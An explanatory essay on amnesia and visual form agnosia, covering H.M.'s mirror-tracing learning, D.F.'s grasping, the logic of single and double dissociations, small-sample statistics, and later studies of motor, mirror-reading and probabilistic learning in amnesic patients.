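# Performing a skill without being able to report it: amnesia, visual form agnosia and the design of tests

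## Memory systems, visual pathways and the logic of dissociations

H.M., who lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery, practised tracing the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over several days, though each day he did not remember having tried it before. D.F., whose brain damage took away her perception of shape, could not report the angle of a slot in front of her. But when she posted a card through the slot, her hand started turning the right way as soon as she began to reach.

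Researchers have used cases like these to argue that human memory consists of several systems and that the visual cortex has two main pathways with different functions. Both theories rest on comparing a test that a patient fails with one that the same patient passes, so a flawed comparison weakens the theory. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported H.M.'s learning in 1962. A group around a different Milner, A. David, studied D.F., and he looks back on that work in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (2017).

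### Kinds of memory

Amnesia here means a severe loss of the ability to form new conscious memories in someone whose intelligence is largely intact. It impairs declarative memory, which is memory for facts and events that a person can consciously recall and state. Amnesic patients keep much of their nondeclarative memory, which consists of lasting effects of experience that show in performance and need no conscious recall. Squire (2009), in *Memory and Brain Systems*, gives the example of a child knocked down by a large dog. Years later, the adult may remember the event (declarative) and may also be afraid of dogs (nondeclarative), but the fear feels like part of the adult's character rather than a memory.

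A declarative memory represents something, so it can be true or false. Squire and Wixted (2011) point out in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.* that nondeclarative memory is neither, because it is a disposition to respond in a certain way. H.M. could be wrong about whether he had traced the star the day before, but his improved tracing, whether clumsy or neat, could not be true or false.

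The word "nondeclarative" describes these abilities only by what they are not, because it had to cover more than skills. In 1980 researchers contrasted declarative knowledge with procedural knowledge, meaning skills. They then found that amnesic patients also kept abilities that were not skills, and in 1988 they introduced the broader term to include habits, simple conditioning, emotional learning and other such abilities. Procedural learning, the gradual gain of a skill through practice, is now considered one kind of nondeclarative memory.

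Priming is a change in how a person processes an item, caused by a recent encounter with it, whether or not the person remembers the encounter. People name a picture of an object about a tenth of a second faster if they have seen the picture before. Squire and Wixted report the same gain in amnesic patients, whether or not the patients could recognise the picture as familiar. Some theorists explain priming and recognition with a single memory signal and attribute the patients' pattern of results to the way each test measures that signal.

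The medial temporal lobe is the inner part of the temporal lobe, which lies at the side of the brain near the ear. It contains the hippocampus and several adjoining strips of cortex, and people need it to form conscious memories. H.M.'s surgeon removed much of it on both sides. Squire and Wixted argue that H.M.'s case does not prove the hippocampus is essential to memory, though it is often cited as proof, because the operation removed so much else. Better evidence came from R.B., who lost one field of the hippocampus on both sides after an interruption of the blood supply in 1978. His memory impairment was lasting and moderately severe, but much milder than H.M.'s. Damage to the hippocampus is therefore enough to impair memory, and damage to the surrounding cortex makes the impairment far worse.

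Nondeclarative memory takes several forms, which depend on several brain structures. Researchers link habits that people acquire slowly through feedback to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, which are clusters of nerve cells deep in each half of the brain. Squire and Dede (2015), in *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems*, also list the cerebellum, the amygdala and the neocortex among the structures that nondeclarative memory depends on.

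### Two visual pathways

Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at the back of the head. From there, the ventral stream runs forward and down into the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs upward into the parietal lobe, near the crown. Milner and his colleague Melvyn Goodale proposed that people depend on the ventral stream to recognise, remember and consciously perceive objects, and on the dorsal stream to guide movements in progress.

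Some of the evidence for this division is anatomical. The dorsal stream has direct connections to structures that control the eye muscles and the limbs. The ventral stream has few or none, and connects instead with regions involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour. So in this theory the pathways differ mainly in where their output goes. Both may carry information about the width of a cup, the ventral stream for recognising it and the dorsal stream for picking it up. But anatomists have found cross-connections between the streams, and Milner expects the two to cooperate in most everyday behaviour.

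D.F. has visual form agnosia, an inability to perceive shape, size or orientation although colour, texture and basic vision are largely intact. Her worst brain damage is in the ventral stream. Researchers often study the visual abilities that remain by measuring grip scaling, which is how people open the hand wider for wider objects while still reaching. In healthy people, the gap between finger and thumb is largest about three quarters of the way to the object, and this maximum closely follows the object's width. Since the fingers have not touched anything yet, vision must be guiding them.

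### One patient against a small group

In *Double Dissociation*, the philosopher Martin Davies (2010) explains why researchers might base a theory of the normal mind on one injured person. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have lost different things, so an average over them may describe neither. Researchers who study single cases therefore treat each patient as a separate constraint on theory. They must assume that the mind has partly independent components, that healthy people share the same ones, and that injury can remove or weaken a component but cannot add a new one.

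Even if that last assumption holds, a patient may pass a test by using intact components in an unusual way. The pass is then weak evidence of how healthy people do the task.

The comparison group is usually a handful of matched controls, healthy people of similar age and education who take the same tests. The researcher also needs to know the chance level, which is the score that guessing would produce. On a two-choice test it is 50%, so a patient who scores 50% has shown no ability. Squire describes severely amnesic patients who scored at chance when they tried to recognise words they had recently seen, while their priming for the same words was fully normal. On a short test, however, a patient can score at chance despite having some ability. Someone who can truly pick the right answer 65% of the time will still get ten or fewer out of twenty about one time in eight.

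A baseline is a measurement taken without the experience under study. For priming, it might be the time a person takes to name new pictures, and for a skill it is usually performance in the first session. Without a baseline, researchers cannot distinguish learning from an ability the person already had.

Then comes the question of how low a score has to be before it counts as a deficit. Many researchers have simply counted how many standard deviations the patient falls below the control average (a *z* score). Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, object that this treats a small sample as if it were the whole population. They use *t*-distributions, which allow for the uncertainty in a small control group. The usual formula is

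*t* = (*x* − *M*) / (*s* × √((*n* + 1)/*n*))

where *x* is the patient's score, *M* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the controls, and *n* is the number of controls. Suppose ten controls average 90 with a standard deviation of 4. By the *z* method, at the conventional 5% level, anything below about 82 is a deficit. By the *t* method the line falls at about 80.5. A patient who scores 81 has a deficit on one method and none on the other.

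### Single and double dissociation

In a dissociation, one ability is impaired while another is intact or much less impaired. The dissociation is classic if the better score is normal, and strong if both scores are below normal but one is far lower. A double dissociation needs two patients, or two groups, with opposite patterns. Here are some invented scores in percent correct, where chance is 50 and the controls are the same ten as above, with a standard deviation of 4 on both tests.

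| Person | Report test | Performance test | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls, average | 90 | 90 | |
| Patient A | 52 | 89 | Classic dissociation |
| Patient B | 52 | 76 | Strong dissociation |
| Patient C | 88 | 55 | Opposite of A; A and C together make a double dissociation |

A patient might score 80% on the report test, which counts as a deficit, and 82% on the performance test, which is within normal limits. By the traditional criteria, this is a classic dissociation, even though the scores differ by only two percentage points. Crawford and colleagues therefore also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores.

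Even Patient A's large gap may arise only because the report test is harder. If both tests draw on one capacity, a healthy person might have 100 units of it, with the report test needing 80 and the performance test 40. An injury that reduces the capacity to 60 units would then ruin the report score without affecting the performance score, and the patient would show a classic dissociation even though only one capacity is involved. The controls' equal averages do not rule this out, because healthy people have enough capacity for both tests and their scores do not show how much more they have than they need.

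Davies cites the psychologist Karl Lashley, who reported in 1930 that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than about 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage lay. In a simpler maze, rats that had lost as much as half the cortex did fine. This result can be explained by the different demands of the two mazes, without supposing a separate brain system for easy ones. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists differences in task demands among the main artefacts in single-case research, along with differences between people from before the injury and reorganisation of the brain after it.

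Patient C failed the performance test but passed the report test, which a single capacity can't explain. Anyone with too little capacity for the performance test (under 40 units) would also have too little for the report test (80 units). The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber made this argument in 1955, when he introduced the term "double dissociation". Squire describes a 1989 study that found a double dissociation in rats. Some rats had damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, and others had damage to the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. Both groups did one task that seemed to need declarative memory and one that seemed to need habit learning. Only the rats with fornix damage did badly on the first, and only the rats with caudate damage did badly on the second.

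A double dissociation is strong evidence for separate functions, though Teuber went too far in calling it "what is needed for conclusive proof". Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can overturn, and he notes that computer models of neural networks have widened the range of candidate explanations. A double dissociation does rule out the simplest rival explanation, which a single dissociation cannot do. H.M.'s mirror drawing and D.F.'s performance on the slot task are each single dissociations, so the opposite pattern has to come from other people, such as patients who can describe an object well but reach for it badly.

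### What a test requires

Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction famous in the 1960s. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence, for example, still knows the grammar. A low score may therefore mean that the person lacks the ability, or that they failed to meet an auxiliary task demand, something the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Someone who is good at arithmetic may fail a problem written in Finnish because they can't read it. A high score can also mislead if the person can reach the right answer without using the ability being tested.

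Auxiliary demands come from the test format, which is everything about a test except the ability in question: instructions, cues, layout, the kind of response, practice, time and tools. For H.M. and D.F., the important difference in format is between report tests and performance tests. A report test requires the person to state, match or recognise something, while in a performance test the researcher infers the ability from what the person does, without asking for a report. Schacter, Chiu and Ochsner (1993) give examples of performance tests for memory: completing a fragment of a word, choosing which of two items one prefers, or reading inverted text. Earlier study can change how people do on all of these tasks, and none requires them to remember having studied.

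In manual estimation, a person shows the width of an object with finger and thumb without reaching for it. This counts as a report rather than a performance test, even though it uses much the same muscles as grasping, because the person is answering the question "how wide is it?"

"Cannot report" also covers three different failures. The first is having no memory of the practice. H.M. did not remember the earlier sessions, though he could see the star well enough and understood what to do with it. The second is being unable to state what one has learned. Most cyclists cannot explain how they keep a bicycle upright, even though they remember learning to ride and can see the bicycle. The third is a lack of conscious perception of the thing one is acting on. D.F. could know that she was posting a card, and remember posting one a minute earlier, and still have no idea which way the slot was tilted.

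Each failure needs a separate question: "Have you done this before?", "What is the rule?" or "What angle is it?", because a patient may fail one and answer the others without trouble. If an experimenter asks only whether an amnesic patient remembers the training, a "no" does not show whether the patient could have stated the rule.

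## H.M. learns to trace a star in a mirror

Brenda Milner asked H.M. the first of these questions, whether he had done the task before. The first report didn't compare him with anyone else, which limits the conclusions that can be drawn from his improvement.

### The operation

H.M. (Henry Molaison) had severe epilepsy. Nobody knows what caused it, but three cousins on his father's side also had epilepsy, and a head injury had left him unconscious at the age of nine. In the 11 years before his operation he had more than 50 major convulsions a year and numerous minor attacks every day, despite taking drugs at close to toxic doses. In 1953, when H.M. was 27, the neurosurgeon William Beecher Scoville performed an experimental operation, removing the inner part of both temporal lobes, including the amygdala and much of the hippocampus. Scans in the 1990s showed that Scoville had removed less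 than he estimated and had spared some cortex towards the back of the region.

The operation worked as a treatment for epilepsy. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reported that H.M. now had major convulsions only once every two or three years. But his amnesia covered every kind of material, from words and faces to tunes and the events of the day. His IQ rose from 104 shortly before the operation to 112 in 1955 and 118 in 1962. Milner and her colleagues thought it might have risen because he was having fewer seizures, since he had previously had as many as 12 minor attacks in a two-hour testing session. In 1962 he scored 64 on a standard memory test with a similar scale, where 100 is the average. Someone with an IQ of 118 can follow an examiner's instructions, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain such a low memory score.

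"Every day is alone in itself," H.M. told the researchers. After six months of weekday work mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard display frames, he could not describe the job, the place or the route there. Yet he drew an accurate floor plan of the bungalow where he had lived for eight years, having moved there after the operation. He had very little declarative memory for his later life, but with enough repetition he could learn a few facts that he could report.

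### Three days with the star

The task used a star drawn on paper as two outlines, one just inside the other. H.M. had to draw a pencil line all the way round in the gap between them while seeing his hand, the pencil and the star only in a mirror. Because the mirror reverses direction, the natural correction pushes a straying pencil further off course, and the corners are especially awkward. Milner timed him and counted an error when the line crossed an outline.

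H.M.'s times and errors fell within each session and from one day to the next, over three days. The gain between days matters more because he could not remember the previous day's attempts. Within a session, he might have improved by keeping his last attempt in mind, since his short-term memory was normal.

Milner looked back on the experiment in a 2013 abstract for a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). She wrote that H.M. had acquired the skill "at a normal rate" and that on the last trial he was still unaware that he had ever done the task. The first report showed that he improved on his own early attempts, but it gave no control data, so it could not have established that his rate of learning was normal.

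Her question also left open whether he could have explained his technique while he was using it. A card-sorting test he took in 1962 gives a hint. The person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, and has to work out from the examiner's responses which principle is correct and when it has changed. H.M. completed all six stages without difficulty, but at the end he wrongly assumed he had used one principle throughout. He may have forgotten the earlier principles rather than been unable to state a rule.

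### A maze he could not see

Suzanne Corkin, who had studied under Milner, published a test in 1965 that separated two kinds of learning within one task. H.M. guided a stylus through a maze by touch and had to learn the correct sequence of turns. With practice his times fell because he moved the stylus more quickly, but he made no fewer errors and never learned the route.

Both measures came from the same attempts, with the same instructions and apparatus, so a difference in test format cannot easily explain why only one improved. Mirror tracing was a more favourable test than the maze because the star stays in view the whole time, so nobody has to remember where the line goes next. Milner, Corkin and Teuber later found that H.M. could retain something of very simple mazes if the sequence of turns was short enough to fit within his immediate memory span, although even then he learned extremely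 slowly.

In 1968 Corkin compared H.M. with healthy people on several motor tasks, including repetitive tapping, tracking with both hands, and rotary pursuit, in which the person tries to keep a stylus on a target that moves round on a turntable. H.M. improved with practice, but he did less well than the phrase "a normal rate" suggests, and he usually started from a lower level. McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning* that he did worse than matched controls on everything except simple tapping, which they call an underappreciated fact. His learning was slow and erratic, and it levelled off at a lower standard.

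Amnesia may not be the reason for H.M.'s poor scores on this task. Years of taking the anti-epileptic drug phenytoin had probably shrunk his cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and he walked cautiously with his feet wide apart. If amnesia itself caused the poor scores, other amnesic patients should have had trouble too. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients and 66 healthy controls on rotor pursuit, the same task under another name, and all 28 patients learned it normally. One of them, a man called Boswell whose declarative memory was among the worst on record, still had the skill two years later.

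The first report on mirror tracing lacked controls. Three decades later, Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) tested patients with Alzheimer's disease, patients with amnesia and healthy people in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*. Both groups of patients had poor recall and recognition of the sessions, but they learned the skill and kept it for 24 hours as well as the healthy people did. H.M. kept it for nearly a year.

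The researchers also gave the patients a different pattern to trace, and their skill transferred normally. H.M. had therefore learned something more general about moving a pencil while watching it in a mirror than one series of hand movements for one star.

### Looms, joysticks and watering cans

Mirror tracing and rotor pursuit are unusual tasks, and an ability limited to them would matter little outside the laboratory. Cavaco, Anderson and colleagues (2004), in *The scope of preserved procedural memory in amnesia*, therefore invented five tasks that resemble ordinary work. They tested 10 amnesic patients and 25 healthy controls. Four of the patients had had herpes encephalitis, five had suffered a loss of oxygen to the brain and one had had a stroke in the thalamus, so the results would not depend on H.M.'s surgery or his cerebellum.

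In the first task, people wove fabric on a real loom by repeating a five-step routine. In the second, they traced geometric figures that drifted across a touch screen. In the third, they used a joystick that moved a cursor in the wrong direction. In the fourth, they poured water from a watering can into narrow cylinders 20 centimetres below, and in the fifth, they pressed five hidden buttons in a fixed order. Everyone practised on one day and came back after 24 hours and again after two to three months.

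| Task | Patients' first attempt | Skill kept after 24 hours | Skill kept after two to three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving | Slower than controls | Both groups | Both groups |
| Tracing moving figures | Similar to controls | Both groups | Patients only |
| Reversed joystick | Slower than controls | Borderline in both groups | Controls only |
| Pouring | Less accurate than controls | Controls only | Neither group |
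| Hidden buttons | Similar to controls | Neither group | Neither group |

The patients improved on all five tasks during the first day. After adjusting for each group's starting performance, Cavaco and colleagues found no reliable difference in how fast the groups learned, but with only 10 patients they could easily have missed a modest difference.

Retention was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The summary states that the patients kept all five skills, but nobody retained anything on the hidden buttons, so that task cannot show whether amnesia affects retention. Retention was worst for the buttons, which people learned first, and best for weaving, which they learned last, with the other tasks packed in between. This order may partly explain the results, because learning a second motor task soon after a first can disrupt memory for the first.

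Before the second session, the researchers checked what people could report. On open questions, such as what had appeared on the screen during the keyboard task, the patients scored about 15% and the controls 78.5%. Three patients recalled nothing. The patients also heard 40 sentences, each describing a task, and had to say whether they had done it. Only six of the sentences were true, so answering "no" every time would have scored 85%. The patients got 79% right and the controls 97%.

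The evidence for preserved skill learning in amnesia is therefore strong, and it no longer comes from H.M. alone. But all these tasks were highly structured. The goal was obvious, and the experimenters explained the procedure. In the weaving task, an experimenter also corrected every mistake, and patients never had to remember what the loom was for.

### Does the patient have to be told?

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), the philosopher Jason Stanley and the neurologist John Krakauer point out that H.M. received spoken instructions each time he did the mirror task. He used them and then forgot them. Stanley and Krakauer think this help makes it easy to overlook half of what a skill is. On their view, someone who has a skill knows what to do to start exercising it, and this is knowledge of facts. A tennis player who had to be told at every match what a racket is, and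 what the point of the game is, would not be a skilled tennis player.

They argue that H.M. acquired only "motor acuity", meaning that movements become smoother and less variable with practice. They compare it with getting better at judging the tilt of a line. Neuroscientists called this component "procedural knowledge", then treated it as the whole of motor skill.

Stanley and Krakauer's best evidence comes from a study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could work out by looking at them. The patients got better at handling the tools over several days, but only because the researchers explained each tool again every day. Healthy people doing the same task could also have remembered small discoveries, such as that a certain posture helps, and tried them out the next day. Stanley and Krakauer expect that healthy people would outperform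 the patients by doing this, even if both groups' movements became precise at the same rate.

This is a convincing account of tennis, but it weakens Milner's result less than it might seem to. H.M. heard the same instructions on the first day and the third, so they cannot explain why he did better on the third. He may have needed them to show what he had learned, but something else must have lasted overnight.

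Six years earlier, however, Krakauer had helped to publish evidence that casts doubt on whether H.M. always needed them. *Towards a computational neuropsychology of action* (Krakauer and Shadmehr, 2007) describes how, in 1997, Reza Shadmehr drove a robotic arm from Baltimore to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to test H.M., who was then 71. At first H.M. sat quietly in front of the machine and waited, as newcomers do. Shadmehr asked him to hold the handle, look at the screen and steer a cursor to a target, which exploded when he reached it in time. Then the robot started pushing his hand off course, and with practice he learned to push back.

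Four hours later H.M. said he had never seen the robot. The experimenters moved its arm aside and asked him only to sit down. He reached for the handle, pulled it towards him and looked at the screen. When a target appeared, he moved as if he expected the robot to push him, although it was not pushing. The next day he again took the handle without anyone speaking and moved the cursor to its starting position.

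Shadmehr (2013) adds in *A life without memories*, a first-hand account, that the explosions delighted H.M. because they reminded him of hunting birds as a boy, a story he retold every few minutes. Krakauer and Shadmehr suspect that he reached for the handle because of this pleasure, and that a plain numerical score might not have had the same effect.

This was an incidental observation of one patient, and people tend to reach for a handle anyway. *Time-Dependent Motor Memory Processes in Amnesic Subjects* (Shadmehr et al., 1998) reports the formal experiment, which examined how motor memories change with time in five amnesic patients. Still, H.M. had not reached for the handle the first time. The most likely explanation is that he had retained some of "what to do" along with the movements.

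Stanley and Krakauer could accept this, because they deny that a person must be able to put knowledge into words. Their example is a punch-drunk boxer who can explain how to fight a left-hander only by swinging his fists and saying "this is how". By that standard, perhaps H.M. knew how to start the robot task and showed it by taking the handle. Stanley and Krakauer could then still say that skill needs knowledge, but they would have to give up the claim that patients like H.M. cannot retain the relevant knowledge.

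The published replies are mostly about philosophy rather than H.M.'s case. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, agree that skill and knowledge depend on each other. They object to treating knowledge as a hidden state that comes first and steers the body, and would rather look for it in the skilled performance itself. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, agrees with Stanley and Krakauer. De Brigard, in *Know-How, intellectualism, and memory systems*, thinks it is a mistake to use the science of memory to defend the old division between knowing-how and knowing-that, as several philosophers had done.

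The design of a test can also affect how much instruction a patient needs. McDougle and colleagues studied L.S.J., a woman in her sixties who had lost nearly all of her hippocampus on both sides. In a pilot test, she had to move a small circle onto a larger one, but she kept forgetting that this was the aim. She had been a keen amateur pilot before her illness, so the researchers turned the small circle into an aeroplane and the large one into a runway. She immediately stopped forgetting the aim, though the movements were the same. If the researchers had kept the circles, they might have mistaken her forgetting for poor motor learning.

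### The hippocampus in motor learning

After dealing with the goal problem, McDougle and colleagues tested how well L.S.J. learned on four tasks. They compared her with 40 controls, ten on the three reaching tasks and thirty on a task with keys. In one reaching task, which resembled H.M.'s, she made 900 reaches over three days with the plane's sideways movement mirror-reversed. In another, the plane flew 45 degrees off course, then normally, then off course again, to test whether people adjusted faster the second time. In the third, a robot pushed the hand.

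L.S.J. could improve with practice despite her poor declarative memory, which agrees with the results from H.M. But she tended to do worse than the controls, especially on tasks where it helps to choose a strategy and change it when conditions change. In the fourth task, she flew a helicopter across a grid using keys that moved it in unintuitive directions. She had 70 attempts to learn the route from one starting point to one landing pad, and she failed completely.

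McDougle and colleagues conclude that some motor learning can occur without the medial temporal lobe, but that this region contributes to choosing actions. The comparison in the helicopter task is imperfect because the controls did it at home on their own computers during the pandemic, while L.S.J. did it in a laboratory. However, the setting would need to have a large effect to turn normal learning into none.

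A study of Alzheimer's disease makes the same division with a mathematical model. Sutter, Oostwoud Wijdenes and colleagues (2024), in *Early-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Affects Fast But Not Slow Adaptive Processes*, tested 20 patients and 21 controls with a robot that pushed the hand sideways. In their model, two processes learn to resist the push at the same time, and each follows the rule

*x*(next trial) = *R* × *x*(this trial) + *L* × *e*

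where *x* is how much of the push the process now compensates for, *e* is the error that remains, *L* is the learning rate and *R* is the share of past learning that survives from one trial to the next. The fast process has a high *L* and a lower *R*; the slow process has the reverse. Suppose *R* is 0.85 for the fast process and 0.998 for the slow one. After ten trials with no errors to learn from, the fast process keeps about 20% of what it had learned and the slow process 98%.

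To separate the fast and slow processes, the robot pushed clockwise for 240 trials and then anticlockwise for 30. It then held the hand on a straight path for 50 trials, so that there was no error to correct. The fast process, which has mostly learned the recent anticlockwise push, fades quickly during these trials. The slow process still retains older learning, so people start again to resist a clockwise push that is no longer there. Both groups did this, and the only reliable difference between them was that the patients' fast process retained less from trial to trial.

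Earlier experiments had linked the fast process to declarative memory. For instance, healthy people who memorised a list of words straight after a reaching task lost some of the fast learning but none of the slow. One would therefore expect patients with failing declarative memory to lose fast retention. But Alzheimer's disease affects more than the medial temporal lobe, even early on, so this study cannot show which damage was responsible.

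Most of the other recent work concerns sequences, such as a series of key presses. *The Hippocampus Preorders Movements for Skilled Action Sequences* (2024) used fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, to show that the hippocampus orders the movements of a well-practised sequence before the person starts moving.

Temudo, Dolfen and colleagues (2025), in *The human medial temporal lobe represents memory items in their ordinal position*, tested whether the hippocampus represents the order of movements as it does the order of objects. Thirty healthy people learned a series of eight finger presses and another of eight pictured objects. The researchers scanned them the next day and compared patterns of brain activity between repetitions. If a region encodes that a certain finger comes third, its patterns should be more alike for that finger in third place than for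 mismatched fingers and places. This was true of the hippocampus for both fingers and objects. Its pattern for the third press even resembled its pattern for the third object. When fingers and objects came in random order, the hippocampus showed no sign of encoding either the item or the position alone.

Scans like these can show that the hippocampus is active in a skill, but not that the skill needs it. If H.M. had traced the star before his surgery in 1953, his hippocampus might well have been active, yet he learned the task without most of it. *Hippocampal Ripples during Offline Periods Predict Human Motor Sequence Learning* has the same limit, although it measured hippocampal activity more directly, by recording ripples, which are short bursts of fast electrical activity. People typed a sequence in blocks with rests in between. Ripples during the rests became more frequent from block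 to block, relative to those during typing, and their rate predicted how much people improved.

To test whether a brain region is necessary for a skill, researchers still have to study patients. In 2019 Anna Schapiro and colleagues taught a motor sequence to people with hippocampal amnesia and to matched controls. According to *Investigating the Effects of Seizures on Procedural Memory Performance*, the two groups performed similarly during the learning session, but the hippocampus was crucial for consolidation, the process that stabilises or strengthens a memory after practice. The researchers would have missed this if they had tested people only on the day of practice.

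How well amnesic patients learn a sequence also depends on its structure. In some sequences each item helps to predict the next, while in others a person needs the last two items to know what follows. *A Daytime Nap Does Not Enhance the Retention* describes an experiment in which healthy people learned both kinds equally well, but amnesic patients did worse on the kind that needs two items. Since people can learn such sequences without noticing them, the medial temporal lobe may contribute to motor learning by linking items together, whether or not they can later report the links.

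All of this is consistent with H.M. retaining his mirror-tracing skill for a year. Learning a key sequence requires remembering an order from one day to the next, as did learning the route through Corkin's maze, which he never managed. Tracing the star required no such memory because it was on the paper in front of him every time.

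## Mirror reading, weather prediction and the Tower of Hanoi in amnesia

The skills that H.M. and other amnesic patients kept, from mirror tracing to weaving, all involved moving the hands. From about 1980, researchers tried tasks that need little hand movement, such as reading, forecasting and solving a puzzle. The evidence from reading has held up well, but that from forecasting is disputed, and the most famous result, from the puzzle, was probably wrong.

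### Reading in a mirror

In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire had people read words aloud in a mirror, three nouns to a card, and press a button when they finished each card. Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), in *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, describe the sample as eight patients and six controls. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome, a lasting memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually in heavy drinkers, with damage to the thalamus and nearby structures. Three had lost memory after electroconvulsive therapy, a psychiatric treatment that uses electric current to cause a seizure, and one had a brain injury.

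Everyone read five blocks of ten cards a day for three days, then one more block 13 weeks later. Half the cards were repeated, and the other half had new words every time. A person could get faster on the new words only by getting better at reading mirrored print. On the repeated cards, remembering the words could also help, since someone who made out "lad" and remembered seeing "ladder" earlier didn't need to decode the rest.

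The patients became faster at reading both new and repeated cards. They acquired the skill at about the same rate as the controls and still had it after 13 weeks. Both groups improved more on the repeated cards, but this extra improvement was smaller in the patients, who also did badly at recognising the words they had read. Their extra improvement was probably due to priming.

A comparison of six controls with eight patients who had three different conditions among them is weak support for "the same rate". Oudman and colleagues reviewed this study and two later ones, and conclude that people with Korsakoff's syndrome can learn mirror reading but need more sessions than healthy people.

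One of those later studies, by Martone and colleagues in 1984, is more informative because it included patients with the opposite problem. Ten people with Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that damages the basal ganglia, recognised the words they had read but did not learn to read mirrored print at a normal rate. Eight people with Korsakoff's syndrome learned at a normal rate but did not recognise the words. Mirror reading can't just be the easier of the two tests, because the Huntington's patients had more trouble with it.

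### Knowing how and knowing that

Cohen and Squire concluded that amnesia spares "knowing how", such as knowing how to read mirrored print, and impairs "knowing that", such as knowing that "ladder" was on the card. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made this distinction famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that a skilled action shows a kind of knowledge that is not knowledge of facts, and rejected the view that acting intelligently always means applying truths one has already considered.

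Ryle meant more by "knowing how" than reading faster. Stanley and Krakauer note that he distinguished skills from habits. His example is a clown who trips and tumbles just as clumsy people do, but on purpose, after much rehearsal and where the children can see him. Mirror-reading times measure a patient's improvement but not this sort of control. Stanley and Krakauer also think the phrase "procedural knowledge" contradicts itself, because they cannot see what knowledge of an action would be if it were not knowledge of facts. Memory researchers can avoid that objection by talking about dispositions instead of knowledge, but they then lose the link to Ryle.

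A better example of knowing how without knowing that comes from arithmetic. Charness and colleagues taught one man with Korsakoff's syndrome and seven healthy people an algorithm for squaring two-digit numbers, in seven sessions on separate days. He applied it at the same rate as the others, but he couldn't describe it when asked, and he couldn't deal with exceptions to it. The researchers suggest that he had learned it as a chain in which each step led directly to the next. If so, he lacked the overview of the method that he needed to recognize when to depart from it.

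Amnesic patients can also learn to make judgements. In *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, published in 1992, 13 patients and 14 controls studied letter strings that obeyed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. They then judged whether new strings obeyed the rules. The patients judged the new strings as well as the controls did, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

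### A forecast from four cards

Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (1994), wanted a task in which remembering particular events would help little. A computer shows one, two or three of four tarot cards, in one of 14 possible combinations. The person predicts sun or rain and then sees the outcome. Each card is linked to the weather only by a probability, so even a sensible forecast is sometimes wrong.

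Hopkins, Myers and colleagues (2004), in *Impaired probabilistic category learning in hypoxic subjects with hippocampal damage*, used a version in which the outcome is sun on 80% of the trials that include card 1, 60% for card 2, 40% for card 3 and 20% for card 4. Suppose that cards 1, 2 and 4 appear together. In terms of odds, card 1 favours sun by 4 to 1 and card 2 by 3 to 2, while card 4 puts sun at 1 to 4. If each card counts as independent evidence, the odds multiply:

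4/1 × 3/2 × 1/4 = 3/2

Cards 1 and 4 cancel out, so card 2 leaves a 60% chance of sun. The person presses "sun". 40% of the time, the computer will show a rain cloud and a frowning face and shorten the score bar, but the researchers will still mark the answer as correct because they score each answer against the more likely outcome. Someone who scored 100% on this measure would have predicted the actual weather on only 83% of trials.

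In a 1994 study by Knowlton and colleagues, amnesic patients and controls learned at the same rate for about the first 50 trials, improving from 50% correct to about 65%. After that the controls did better, which the researchers attributed to their declarative memory. When some people were interrupted for five minutes, both groups kept much of what they had learned, so they had not just been holding it in short-term memory.

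Two years later Knowlton, Mangels and Squire gave the task to people with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the basal ganglia. These patients remembered the training session normally but failed to learn the forecasts, whereas amnesic patients learned the forecasts normally but remembered the session very poorly. This double dissociation matches the one in rats with damage to the fornix or the caudate nucleus. Knowlton and colleagues concluded that the striatum is essential for learning associations gradually, including those that don't involve movement.

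### What a score of 65% can mean

Scans had confirmed hippocampal damage in only three of the eight amnesic patients in the 1994 study. Hopkins and colleagues therefore recruited nine people whose amnesia followed a lack of oxygen to the brain, for instance from carbon monoxide poisoning, and whose damage seemed to be mainly in the hippocampus. Seven of them did the weather task. Over 200 trials they averaged 61.6%, and the controls averaged 83.8%.

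Eight patients did a second task with the same probabilities. They saw a toy potato-head wearing some combination of hat, moustache, glasses and bow tie, and had to guess whether it wanted vanilla or chocolate ice cream. The patients averaged 59.8% correct and the controls 76.8%, with the patients already behind in the first 50 trials.

The patients in the two studies scored much the same, so the apparent contradiction comes from the controls, who scored about 65% in 1994 and 84% in 2004. The comparison is rough, because one figure is the level people reached early in training and the other is an average over the whole task. Hopkins and colleagues offer age as a plausible reason for the gap. People in the 1994 study were over 63 on average, about 20 years older than those in 2004, and pilot work by Hopkins and colleagues suggested that healthy older people do worse on this task. The controls'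 low scores in 1994 could therefore have made the amnesic patients look normal.

The 2004 study also has problems. Its controls had about four more years of education than the patients, though a statistical adjustment for this made no difference. A more serious problem is that neither group's scores rose reliably from one block of 50 trials to the next. Because the test showed no clear learning even in healthy people, it is a poor way to measure how much learning the patients had lost.

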